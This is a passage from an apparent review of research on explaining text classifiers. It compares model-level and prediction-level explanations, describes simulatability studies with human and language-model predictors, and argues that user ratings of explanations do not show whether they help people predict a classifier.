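To find a systematic error, people have to notice a pattern across texts. A single explanation can expose such an error, as the word "Posting" did in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, but only if someone happens to examine the right text. Crowd workers in Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues' study helped correct such an error by inspecting a word cloud for every filter, but the study doesn't show that they would have done worse with explanations of single posts.

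*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) notes that most research on debugging with explanations uses prediction-level ones. Its method combines these into model-level descriptions, so a developer can examine one text or a whole dataset. This seems sensible, because the model-level description shows that a pattern recurs and the individual texts show how it affects predictions. The argument for model-level explanations in this task relies more on such reasoning than on controlled comparisons.

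Neither level shows whether a pattern is an error. The linear classifier used by Lai and colleagues associates "Chicago" with fake reviews, and they suggest that people who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. But all the hotels in the dataset are in Chicago, and in a review of a New York hotel, a comparison with Chicago might instead suggest a real stay. Someone who knows how the researchers collected the data is more likely to spot this problem. In interviews before the main experiments, all 12 participants who had studied highlighted examples were confused about why the words counted as evidence.

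### Tests with language models

More recent studies mostly test explanations that a language model writes for a single answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth used yes-or-no questions, which resemble two-label classification but test general knowledge. Participants saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to an edited question, such as "Do some birds fly?" instead of "Do all birds fly?" They predicted first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The explanations improved people's predictions, as well as those of language models given the same test.

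The improvement depended heavily on which model was predicting. Averaged over conditions, explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by 30 to 32 percentage points and a stronger one's by 15 to 16. The stronger model had less room to improve because it could already predict more answers without explanations. Step-by-step reasoning was no more useful than a justification written after the answer. These results are more encouraging than Hase and Bansal's for text, but the task and the form of explanation differ, so we can't tell whether language models have become easier to predict.

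Mayne and colleagues also found that self-explanations help with counterfactual simulation, but their predictors were language models. Both studies test prediction-level explanations on cases close to the explained one, where such explanations should do best. Neither study shows whether someone who has read a model's written rulebook could predict its label for an unrelated text.

*ConSim* (2025) describes a design that could compare the levels directly. The predictor first receives a description of the task and, optionally, a global explanation. It then studies examples with the classifier's outputs and, optionally, local explanations. Finally, it predicts the outputs for new texts, which come without local explanations. Running the test with neither type of explanation, each one alone and both together would show what each level contributes. But *ConSim* uses a language model instead of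 people as the predictor. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such a predictor can bypass the explanation, so any result would need checking with human participants.

### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people whether an explanation is clear or useful is much easier than running a simulation test. Hase and Bansal did both. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed why the classifier had given its output. LIME received the highest average rating for text, 4.78, although it had improved predictions by only about one percentage point. A one-point higher rating was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, so Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings indicate which explanations help.

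Participants in Schoenegger and colleagues' study considered LIME the most useful method, even though it made their predictions worse. In Lai and colleagues' first experiment, about 90% of participants found the tutorial combining guidelines and examples useful, a higher share than for any other tutorial, but it did not make them significantly more accurate than the others did. In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024), explanations changed participants' accuracy at predicting the classifier by at least 12.9%, but participants' confidence did not follow the same trend.

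These results make sense because people rate an explanation by comparing it with their own idea of a good reason, and they may never find out whether it would have led them to the wrong prediction. If the word "terrible" is highlighted, the explanation seems clear even if the classifier would give the same label without that word. We therefore can't tell from the ratings of HINT's topics and SelfExplain's phrases whether either would help people predict what the classifier will do.
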